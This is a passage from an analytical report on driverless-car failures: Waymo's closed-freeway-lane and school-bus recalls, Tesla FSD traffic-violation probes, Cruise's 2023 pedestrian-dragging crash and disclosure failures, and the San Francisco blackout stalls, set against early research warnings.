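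The day after the Burlingame entries, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to overtake California Highway Patrol officers who were running a traffic break, in which patrol vehicles hold back all the traffic behind them. The car moved briefly onto the shoulder before an officer swerved in front of it.

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from driverless operation on California's freeways. The ban applied to its permits for both deployment and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman said in KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* that the operations posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering zones where people were working, despite the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May incidents. The ban will stay in place until Waymo shows the DMV that it has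 fixed the problem.

When the ban became public on 17 November, Waymo also paused driverless freeway trips in the rest of the country. It had offered them in five areas, the original three plus Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The company told Newsweek that it wanted to "evaluate our performance" and would keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

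Two days later, on 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls. One, numbered 26E086, covers cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. Waymo was still working on the remedy when it announced this recall. The other concerns junctions where a person directs traffic by hand.

| Dates in 2026 | Incidents reported | What Waymo did next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 and 19 April | 6, in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved its response to closures |
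| 18 May | 7, in the Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again, recalled the software, reopened from 25 June |
| 1 October to 9 November | 11 | Paused freeway driving nationwide after California's ban and filed a second recall |

News reports give both 3,871 and 4,488 vehicles for these recalls because the recalls cover different systems. The June recall covers 3,871 of Waymo's fifth-generation systems, because only those could drive on freeways without a human driver. The November recalls each cover 4,488 fifth- and sixth-generation systems.

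Waymo replied that nobody had reported a collision or an injury from the closed-lane incidents, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). In a statement quoted by Potter, it also called the episodes "largely isolated", and it has claimed a 95 per cent reduction in serious crashes compared with human drivers. The lack of reported collisions or injuries is weak evidence of safety. If each entry into a closed lane had an independent one-in-ten chance of a collision, 11 entries in a row would still pass without one about 31 per cent of the time (0.9¹¹).

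A low overall crash rate doesn't resolve the DMV's concern either, because a car could be much safer than a human driver on average and still expose road workers to a danger they would rarely face from human drivers. These entries into road closures are also missing from the federal crash data, since the cars hit nothing.

### Police officers and fire crews

Claims Journal reported that the recall over manual traffic control came after a collision in which a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Rivers described the defect as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. A human driver would normally assume that an instruction to wait still applies when a lorry passes in front of the officer. The failure resembles Cruise's collision with the articulated bus, which also began when a car lost sight of something it still needed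 to track. Waymo had completed the software update on 6 November, 13 days before it filed the recall.

San Francisco's fire crews had struggled with driverless cars several years earlier. In April 2022, a Cruise car met a fire engine that had moved into the oncoming lane to get past a double-parked rubbish lorry. The car stopped and blocked the engine until the lorry's driver ran back and moved the lorry. Cruise said its car had correctly given way and contacted remote assistance. That June, a Cruise car ran over a hose that firefighters were using. In January 2023, firefighters broke the front window of another Cruise car to stop it driving towards their hoses.

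After a mass shooting in the Mission District in June 2023, a police officer complained that a stationary Cruise car was blocking emergency vehicles. Cruise disputed this and said responders could get past.

By August 2023, the fire department had logged 55 cases of interference by driverless cars that year. The log has no rate per mile and no comparable count for human drivers, who also get in the way, though a firefighter can tell a human driver to reverse. The April 2022 case is especially hard to write requirements for, because the car seems to have followed a sensible rule. Stopping for a fire engine is normally right, but this engine needed the space where the car had stopped.

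California has since given crews a remedy that does not depend on the car recognising an emergency. Under its 2026 rules, emergency officials can send a company an electronic request to keep its fleet out of an area, and the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. This works well for a fire that lasts an hour, but it would not have helped the engine stuck behind the rubbish lorry, because somebody must first send the request and two minutes is a long time on the way to a fire.

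### Red lights, wrong lanes and Tesla

Tesla's FSD has allegedly broken ordinary traffic rules, whereas robotaxis had trouble mostly when people or cones changed those rules. In October 2025 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE25012, covering about 2.88 million Teslas. The agency had linked 58 reports of traffic violations to FSD, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Some cars had run red lights, and in six cases the car then collided with another vehicle. Others had turned into oncoming lanes, crossed double yellow lines, or gone straight from a turn-only lane.

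By December 2025 the count had reached 80, with 62 complaints from drivers, 14 reports from Tesla and 4 from the media. NHTSA asked Tesla for detailed records that month and later extended the deadline to 23 February 2026. The agency was still gathering evidence and had not concluded that the cars had a defect. It is also hard to tell from 80 reports how often the problem occurs, because FSD users drive enormous distances. Human drivers run red lights too, and those who do kill more than 1,000 people a year in the United States.

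In October 2026, NHTSA began to evaluate a separate petition about Tesla's robotaxis. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records an allegation that these cars, which number an estimated 1,000, speed past schools. So far the petitioner has supplied only three links to video footage, and the agency lists no crashes.

Salay and colleagues advised against end-to-end designs partly because engineers can no longer assign a safety requirement to a particular component and check it there, which is a reason to expect trouble with simple traffic rules. Tesla moved FSD's city driving to such a design with version 12, and said that a single neural network replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. Engineers can read a hand-written rule to stop at red lights and test it by itself, but they cannot isolate that rule in a network trained on video of human driving,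 even if the network stops at nearly every red light.

Elon Musk demonstrated an early version in a live broadcast in August 2023 and had to intervene when the car began to drive through a red light. It had apparently responded to a green arrow for the turning lane. That mistake would fit Salay and colleagues' concern, but a hand-written program could also match the wrong light to a lane. NHTSA would have to find out which component failed, and an end-to-end design makes this harder.

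### Common rules and unusual places

The software failed at freeway lane closures and red lights, which are both common. Road crews close freeway lanes every night, and Tesla's cars must have recorded a very large number of red lights. Varshney's warning about sparse data and Koopman and Wagner's wheelchair example had led readers to expect that learned software would fail mostly in rare cases.

Common situations dominate the record of failures partly because cars meet them so often, and the software could still be worst at rare ones. Suppose a car meets some strange object once in 10 million miles and handles it wrongly half the time. It will fail 0.05 times per million miles. If the car meets a lane closure once in 1,000 miles and handles 99.99 per cent of closures correctly, it will fail 0.1 times per million miles. Closures then cause twice as many failures as the strange object, although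 the software handles them far more reliably.

The entries also appear to be clustered. Waymo's 13 entries in April and May fell on three dates, and its three on 9 November seem to have involved a single closure. A layout that causes one car to fail may do the same to every car that arrives that night, much as two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup. NHTSA also noted that several of the Tesla red-light reports came from the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and said that Tesla had since taken action to fix the problem there.

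The early expectation that failures would occur in rare cases was a misleading guide to where developers should look. They would have found these failures sooner by testing many versions of ordinary lane closures than by searching for wheelchair users and armadillos. Lane closures and traffic lights are common, but it may be partly true that these particular layouts were rare, and the Joppa reports support that view. However, every junction is unique if an engineer describes it in enough detail, so a prediction that failures will occur in rare cases can't be wrong if rarity is judged by exact layout.

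### What Koopman and Wagner got right

Koopman and Wagner's general warning about incomplete requirements is still too broad to count as more than a hazard match. Their proviso is much more specific. It implies that a car kept to a restricted domain will get into danger by failing to recognise that it has left that domain, which rules out cases where the car recognised the boundary and crossed it anyway. Waymo stated in its June filing that the Phoenix cars "did not recognize" the ramp closure signs, so those six entries are a mechanism match, one of the clearest in the record.

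The seven Bay Area entries must score "unknown" because Waymo did not separate the cars that failed to recognise the closure from those with the wrong priorities. The 11 autumn incidents must also score "unknown" until Waymo explains why its June repair was not enough. If wrong priorities turn out to be the main cause, the proviso would have missed the larger part of the problem, since even perfect recognition would not have kept those cars out.

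The warning about exceptions is at most a hazard match for the failures involving hand signals and fire engines. A reader of the 2016 paper would have known to expect trouble with unusual traffic control, but not that a car would obey an officer and then drive on after losing sight of the officer. Salay and colleagues' objection to end-to-end learning could become a mechanism match for Teslas running red lights, depending on what NHTSA finds. None of the papers estimated how often such failures would happen.

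Restricting the domain worked whenever Waymo kept its cars off freeways, because a car that is not on a freeway cannot enter a closed freeway lane. Waymo made a plausible repair in April and a more thorough one in June, but each time it resumed freeway driving, its cars entered closed lanes again, within about a month of the first repair and about three months of the second. Koopman and Wagner's plan did not include a test for deciding when a repair is good enough to widen the domain again.

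## Software updates that break earlier behaviour

Waymo's freeway repairs did not fix the intended problem. An update can also break something that the previous version did correctly, which software engineers call a regression. Such an update caused Waymo's cars to start driving past stopped school buses in September 2025, although it does not explain every case.

### Why a small change may need a large test

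Koopman and Wagner warned in 2016 that even a small change to a model's training data can produce very different learned rules. If engineers add images of wheelchair users to a pedestrian detector's training set, for example, the retrained detector may respond differently to cyclists. Developers would therefore normally have to revalidate the whole component after every fix.

When engineers change a function in hand-written code, they can usually trace which parts of the program use it and retest only those parts. ISO 26262 requires this tracing, which is called impact analysis. It works poorly on a neural network because retraining adjusts most of the network's weights at once.

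A better average score can hide a regression. Suppose a developer runs two versions of the software through the same 10,000 situations, and the old version fails in 100 and the new one in 80. If both versions fail in only 50 of the same situations, the new one fails in 30 that the old one handled correctly.

D. Sculley and colleagues at Google had described a broader problem in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), summed up as "changing anything changes everything". If engineers alter one input to a model, retraining may change how much weight the model gives to all the others. The effect can also spread between components. If one component's estimates are always too low and engineers have tuned a second component to work with them, correcting the estimates causes the second component to make mistakes, even though nobody has changed it. The danger is greatest when the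 people who improve a component don't know who else uses its output. One remedy Sculley's team suggested was to keep a frozen copy of the old output until its users have checked the new one.

### The release of 20 August 2025

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing. Waymo's software has a feature that keeps its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that cars running this release would stop for a school bus, calculate that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drive on to get out of the way.

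Waymo did not publish the calculation, but an invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the feature moves the car whenever the predicted chance that a waiting bus is about to pull out exceeds 50 per cent. The old software estimates that chance at 20 per cent while children are boarding, so the car does not move. The new software predicts traffic better overall, but in a few of these cases it estimates 60 per cent, and the unchanged feature sends the car past an extended stop arm.

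In dependability terms, the update activated a dormant fault. The design had let the car prioritise clearing the way for a bus over staying stopped for it, but according to Waymo this had caused no such behaviour before the August release. The repair reversed the priority and kept the new prediction method. That was probably wiser than restoring the old predictions, since the next change to them might have activated the same fault again.

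On 22 September, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street on the bus's right. It stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm. A media report of the incident led NHTSA to open a preliminary evaluation, PE25013 (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

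| Date in 2025 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 20 August | Date of the release that changed the predictions |
| Mid-September | Waymo deployed the release widely |
| 22 September | First event that Waymo later traced to the change |
| October | Waymo's engineers identified the cause and wrote a fix |
| 17 October | NHTSA opened PE25013 |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee approved a hotfix outside the normal release schedule |
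| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installed the hotfix across the fleet |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo filed recall 25E084, covering 3,067 systems |

The last car was repaired eight weeks after the first known event. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the defect, all dated between 25 September and 14 November, and said no collisions had occurred.

However, the August release may not account for all the violations that autumn. School bus cameras in Austin, Texas, filmed 19 violations by Waymo cars between 19 August and 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. At least seven of these are not among Waymo's 12 citations. Some of the difference may be paperwork, but the filming period also began about a month before Waymo had deployed the release widely. Waymo's filing describes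 engineers investigating "increased rates" of cars passing school buses, which suggests, but does not prove, that its cars had passed some buses illegally before the update.

### Violations after the fix

Waymo told the Austin district on 5 November that software updates were in place to resolve the problem. The district replied on 20 November that five of the 19 violations had happened since then, according to Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem*. These five are weak evidence against the updates, because Waymo installed them between 5 and 17 November and the cars involved may still have had the old software.

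The district also demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., School Transportation News reported in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo refused. On 24 November, Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025) whether it would stop operating during those hours and whether it planned to file a recall for its fix. When Waymo announced the recall on 5 December, it said the updates it had already made were sufficient and that it would not suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

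CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* reported that the district had counted 20 violations by early December, and School Transportation News gave a total of 24 by mid-January. The rate fell from 1.5 violations a week before the hotfix to about 0.6 a week after it, with five violations in two months. The hotfix may have helped, but schools were also closed for the holidays during part of that time.

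One of the January violations had a different cause. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car on East Oltorf Street in Austin stopped for a school bus on the other side of the road. It then sent a question to remote assistance staff, who guide driverless cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. No crash occurred, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

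Nothing the NTSB has published about this incident suggests that the car was making way for the bus. The car referred the decision to a person, which Varshney called a reject option, and that person made the mistake. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The NTSB opened an investigation, HWY26FH007, on 23 January, after the district documented more than 20 violations, according to Education Week (2026). The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

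### The recall query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed PE25013 and opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the fix was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), citing the agency's filing, notes that NHTSA kept the total confidential.

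The figures show that cars with the fix kept passing stopped school buses. The fix may still have reduced the rate of incidents, even though most of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, while nearly a year passed between the end of the repair and the opening of the query. If the fix had cut incidents from ten a week to two, for example, there would have been about 90 in the nine weeks before it and 100 in the 50 weeks after it. To judge how well the fix worked, NHTSA would need the number of incidents per encounter with a stopped bus.

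Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). The reply implies that citations continued for some months after the repair. If they did stop in March, a later update may have been the reason, but schools also close for the summer, and a car is unlikely to be cited for passing a bus that has no camera.

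The company's other defence is that no collision resulted and that the cars could still detect pedestrians as they drove past. That offers limited reassurance, because children often cross directly in front of the bus, where it hides them from approaching cars. At 20 mph, a car braking at 7 m/s² needs almost 6 metres to stop even if it reacts instantly, so it would hit a child who stepped out 4 metres ahead. Claims Journal reported that in one of the Austin incidents, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

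Waymo's Safety Board also considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Annual surveys by the state directors of pupil transportation suggest roughly 40 million violations in a school year, and Waymo's cars may well have a lower rate per bus. However, a software release can raise the rate across a whole fleet in the same month, which does not happen with human drivers.

### Tesla's withdrawal of a beta release

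A Tesla regression in October 2021 was much easier to notice. On 23 October, Tesla sent version 10.3 of its Full Self-Driving beta to drivers in its early-access programme. The release could break communication between two chips in the car's computer when the car woke from certain standby modes. Neural networks on one of the chips then ran less consistently and produced false speeds for nearby vehicles, which led to unnecessary collision warnings and sometimes to emergency braking.

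Drivers complained within hours, and Tesla switched off the affected safety features or returned cars to the previous version. It began installing a corrected release on 25 October and four days later filed recall 21V-846, which covered 11,704 cars. It knew of no related crashes.

Tesla had a repair ready in two days, while Waymo took more than six weeks from the first known event to begin installing one. This is partly because a driver notices at once when a car brakes for no reason. A robotaxi that passes a school bus may have nobody inside, and its software registers no error because it has calculated that the car should move. Waymo had to find these events through its own monitoring or learn of them from people outside the company.

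Tesla could also withdraw its release because the previous version was good enough to return to. Withdrawing a release is harder when it fixes other dangers, because those dangers return.

### Testing a fleet that keeps changing

Elon Musk defended the 2021 release by saying that Tesla could not test every hardware configuration in every condition in-house. He was right that complete testing is impossible, but a company can do much better than relying on customers to find faults.

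Road testing alone would have been a slow way to find the school bus defect. Waymo's fleet drove roughly 17 million miles between mid-September and 14 November, and the defect produced 12 known citations, or one per 1.4 million miles. Waymo would have had to drive about three times that distance, or 4.3 million miles, to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one such event. The whole fleet covers that in just over two weeks, but a tenth of the fleet would need about five months. These times are overestimates, because the events were more frequent than the citations. Even so, a company that updates its software every few weeks could not repeat such a test for every behaviour that might have changed. It is also unclear after each update whether miles driven with the old version still count as evidence for the new one.

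Simulation is far more efficient if developers know which situation to test. Suppose an update makes cars drive past one in every 200 stopped school buses. A company that simulates 1,000 varied encounters before each release would have a 99 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰). School buses are an obvious choice for such a test because the rule is simple and the potential victims are children.

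However, the tests must include the circumstances that cause the failure. If the defect appears only when the car seems to be blocking the bus, 1,000 encounters on a wide, empty road will miss it. The simulated bus drivers and pedestrians must also behave realistically. If developers keep adjusting the software until it passes the same 1,000 tests, passing them gradually becomes weaker evidence, so developers need to keep adding new tests.

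Another approach is to limit what an update can affect. One of Koopman and Wagner's simple monitors, for example, could hold the car still while a stop arm is out, whatever the prediction software calculates. Engineers could then change the prediction software without revalidating the monitor each time. But the monitor would still depend on the car detecting the signals, and the car in the January incident needed help detecting them.

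Regulators can also require companies to check their updates. Under UN Regulation No. 156, which applies in Europe and Japan, a carmaker must assess whether an update affects any function the authorities have approved. The United States has no equivalent, and NHTSA usually learns of a bad update after it has reached the road. According to St-Pierre, Waymo told reporters it was open to further discussion of how recall procedures should work for driving software that companies update over time. The present procedure is an odd fit for such software, since Waymo filed its recall three weeks after it had repaired every car, but the filing is the main public source on what went wrong.

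### When a fast fix is worth the risk

Slower updates would also cause harm. In an ordinary recall, owners have to take their cars to a dealer, and many never do. Waymo repaired its whole fleet in 12 days. If it had spent another four weeks testing the hotfix, there would have been about six more violations in Austin, at the recorded rate of 1.5 a week.

Suppose that installing the fix at once had a 10 per cent chance of introducing a new defect, which would also cause 1.5 violations a week and take eight weeks to find and repair. The expected number of violations from the new defect would be 0.1 × 12, or 1.2. Installing the fix at once is clearly better on these assumptions, but not if the new defect could be much more dangerous than the old one.

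By the same reasoning, delay is better when a release corrects nothing urgent. Waymo did not explain why it changed its prediction method in August 2025. If the purpose was smoother driving, a few more weeks of testing would have made little difference to passengers. Companies can therefore reasonably release a narrow safety fix quickly but apply a much stricter standard to a broad change in a component like prediction, which many other parts of the software use.

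### Which warning fits the failure

Sculley and colleagues described the mechanism behind the school bus defect in recall 25E084, in which an intended improvement to one component's output disrupted another component that nobody had changed. Their slogan alone would be too broad to count as a match because it fits any regression. The mechanism they described does count as a mechanism match because it excludes many failures, including those where the changed component is itself at fault. However, they were writing about machine-learning systems in general, a year before the first of the early agendas on driving.

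Koopman and Wagner expected updates to break behaviour that had worked, through changes in training data that alter the learned rules. Their warning is a hazard match in both the Waymo and Tesla cases. Waymo said it had changed its prediction method, which could mean retraining, new code or both, so the mechanism must be scored "unknown". In the Tesla case, only the hazard matches, because the reported cause was a break in communication between chips and involved no change in training data.

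McAllister and colleagues described errors that pass from one stage of the pipeline to the next, which can happen without a software update. Burton and colleagues came closer to anticipating update failures. They asked for evidence that a network would tolerate changes such as a new camera lens, but they did not consider a software component that changes every few weeks. None of these researchers estimated how often updates would cause failures.

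None of these warnings about updates covers the remote agent's wrong answer in January, and NHTSA has yet to explain the other later violations. Koopman and Wagner's remedy, complete revalidation, might still have helped. Waymo reported that it had successfully validated the hotfix before installing it, but a test of whether cars still moved off to avoid blocking a bus could have passed even if they went on passing buses for other reasons. Complete revalidation would have had to check that the cars stayed stopped, including when a remote agent was involved.

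## Stopping safely after a fault, a crash or a power cut

Driverless cars usually stop when they can't work out what to do. The Waymo car in Austin that sent a remote agent a question about a school bus, for example, could stand still while it waited for an answer. But a car has to keep steering and braking until it stops, even if part of it has failed, and it may stop somewhere dangerous. Koopman and Wagner therefore wanted driverless cars to be fail-operational, and their 2016 paper proposed a way to build them.

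### A simple monitor and a short mission

If the controller of a heating system misbehaves, a safety device can switch it off and the house gets cold. Koopman and Wagner started from the same arrangement and added what a moving car needs:

1. A complicated main controller drives the car. It may contain learned components that nobody can fully verify.
2. A much simpler monitor checks what the controller does against safety limits, such as whether the planned path is clear of obstacles. Checking a path is easier than finding one, so engineers can develop the monitor to the highest standard without doing the same for the controller.
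3. If the controller breaks a limit, the monitor shuts it down.
4. A backup takes over for a short failover mission. It pulls the car over or, if it can't do that, stops in the lane.

The backup can be fairly basic because it drives only briefly. Suppose the main controller fails once in 1,000 hours and the backup is no more reliable. If pulling over takes 30 seconds, the chance that the backup fails in that time is about 1 in 120,000, so both fail together only once in 120 million hours. But the backup must be working when it takes over. If an undetected fault has already disabled it in one car in 100, both fail once in 100,000 hours, so the design also needs regular checks of rarely used parts.

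Cruise, the robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, used a graded version of this idea. The engineering consultancy Exponent described it in an analysis of the crash discussed below. Cruise (2024) released that analysis with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's dealings with regulators.

| Degraded state | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A harmless fault that needs servicing | Finishes its shift |
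| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes its trip, under tighter limits if needed, and returns to the depot |
| 3 | A fault that puts its ability to drive at risk | Pulls over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually on the backup system and steers clear of places such as junctions |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

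A car in any of the last three states ends up in a minimal risk condition. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that, despite the name, the remaining risk need not be minimal, because the SAE standard requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash.

This kind of design assumes that the car correctly detects what has happened to it and chooses a safe stop. Koopman and Wagner also considered one car at a time, so they implicitly assumed that a fleet's cars would fail independently. The first two assumptions failed in Cruise's San Francisco crash, and the third failed during a power cut in the same city two years later.

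### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

At about 9:29 p.m., an empty Cruise robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a green light at Fifth and Market Streets. A pedestrian was crossing the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her without braking, throwing her into the robotaxi's path, and then fled.

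| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
| --- | --- |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi begins to brake and steer |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over, with her underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote assistance staff connect to the car |
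| 5.8 | The car enters a degraded state and begins to stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest about 20 feet further on |

Cruise's software selected the car's response to a collision partly based on which side of the car had been hit. After a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. But just before the impact, the pedestrian was so low and close that only her raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, was in the lidar sensors' view. The software classified the collision as a side impact, treated it as less severe, and instructed the car to pull over.

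Even then, the car might have stayed where it was. It was already in the outermost lane, which met the requirement for that manoeuvre, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software searched for a better place to stop.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash, so a monitor watching for malfunctions would have had nothing to trigger it when the car moved off. The software could not establish where the pedestrian was, which is a functional insufficiency of the sort ISO 21448 covers. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The software briefly detected her legs while she was under the car, but did not classify or track them.

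A simple check on wheel rotation eventually stopped the car. Her body resisted the car's motion, and one rear wheel's rotation diverged from the others' until the mismatch triggered a degraded state. Without this check, according to Koopman, the car might have gone on for up to 100 feet. The check supports the case for simple monitors because it worked without recognising a person, but it took about four seconds and would not have helped someone whose body offered less resistance.

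### Whether the car should have waited

The car stood still for only a twentieth of a second. Koopman argued that it should have waited for remote assistance staff to approve any further movement, since it had just hit something its own software treated as a possible person. Koopman's follow-up paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), adds that this wait could have prevented the dragging. Exponent had already conceded that an alert human driver would not have driven on without investigating.

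Waiting would have helped only if the staff had understood the situation. One operator in Arizona recalled seeing the pedestrian thrown onto the car's bonnet, yet the remote centre described the event as a minor collision. The company's investigation never established exactly what the team saw, according to Fortune (2024). Even so, the car would have stayed where it was during any confusion, and bystanders or the emergency services could have intervened.

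San Francisco officials had criticised Cruise for months because its cars kept stopping in traffic, and Koopman suggested that this could have encouraged the company to get its cars out of the way quickly. Clearing the lane is sensible after a scraped bumper, but to distinguish that from a person under the wheels, Cruise relied on the same sensors that had just lost track of the pedestrian.

There is also disagreement about whether the first impact was avoidable. Exponent concluded that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. But its own calculations show that braking the moment she landed in the lane would just have avoided contact. Koopman emphasised that the car had sped up by 8 mph while she was crossing in front of it, because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. If it had slowed down instead,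 it would have been further back when the Nissan hit her.

Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, reportedly called the crash an extremely rare "edge case" and kept the fleet running. Later that month, the company calculated that the post-collision defect could contribute to a crash with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023). Cruise had driven a little over 5 million miles in total, so it had roughly a 5 to 39 per cent chance of such a crash by then (1 − *e*^−0.05 to 1 − *e*^−0.5). At the same rate, a fleet that drives 2 million miles a week, as Waymo's did in 2025, would have one every 5 to 50 weeks on average. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and reported that, with the update, the car in the original crash would have stayed where it was.

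### What Cruise disclosed, and the end of its robotaxis

By the morning of 3 October, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Cruise representatives met several agencies that day and planned to play a 45-second video of the whole incident, including the dragging, but not to point the dragging out. In three of the meetings, poor internet connections probably kept regulators from seeing the video clearly. Cruise's one-day and ten-day written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. Its press staff were still telling reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian".

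The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise paused its driverless fleet everywhere two days later. The DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. The law firm Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that anyone had set out to mislead them. This was not an independent finding about intent, because Cruise and GM had hired the firm and it interviewed no regulators. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

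The other penalties were small for a company of Cruise's size. Fortune (2024) reported that California's Public Utilities Commission could have fined Cruise up to $1.5 million and that the company offered $75,000. They settled on $112,500 in June 2024. NHTSA imposed a separate $1.5 million penalty that September over the incomplete crash reports.

The commercial damage was much greater. Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 per cent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, in which it had invested more than $10 billion, and moved the technical work to driver assistance. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. Those reasons are plausible, but the suspension had also taken Cruise's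 driverless service off the road while Waymo's was growing.

### A power cut in San Francisco

Groups of Cruise robotaxis had already stopped at the same time. In June 2022, nearly 60 of the company's cars stopped around San Francisco after losing contact with a company server. In August 2023, about ten of its cars blocked streets in the North Beach district, and Cruise blamed mobile networks overloaded by a music festival. Each car made roughly the decision its designers intended, but the cars in each incident depended on a connection that failed for all of them at once.

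On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in the city, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, and put out many traffic lights. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars stopped in the middle of junctions and other drivers had to swerve round them. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled for two minutes or longer.

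Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. During the blackout on 20 December, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but their requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. A Waymo manager told city supervisors that the problem grew as the blackout continued into the evening, The Voice of San Francisco reported.

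Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles across the country, KQED reported. That can be ample if cars need help independently. If each car needed an operator 1 per cent of the time, 30 operators would be busy on average, and the chance of more than 70 cars needing one at the same moment would be less than one in a hundred million. If a blackout raised the figure to 10 per cent for 800 of the cars, those cars alone would need 80 operators on average, and the rest of the fleet would still need 22. Only the 70 operators and 3,000 vehicles are real figures, but a company could measure demand carefully on ordinary days and still have far too few operators in a blackout.

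The shortage can also make itself worse. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others. Staff might then have to free particular cars first, which Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* says is difficult if the system "treats each AV as independent". Smith called this speculation about Waymo's system, based on a problem seen elsewhere in the industry.

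The phone line for emergency services had the same weakness. City dispatchers called it 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one waited 53 minutes. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand and that stalled cars had delayed an ambulance and blocked fire crews, including some heading to the substation fire.

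### Fewer questions from the cars

Waymo paused its service during the blackout and told its cars to park. It then updated their software so that they receive information about regional outages and cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. In a widespread outage, the company can now message the whole fleet, and cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", a Waymo manager said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). Waymo also told supervisors that it had improved its staffing for major incidents and its system for prioritising problems.

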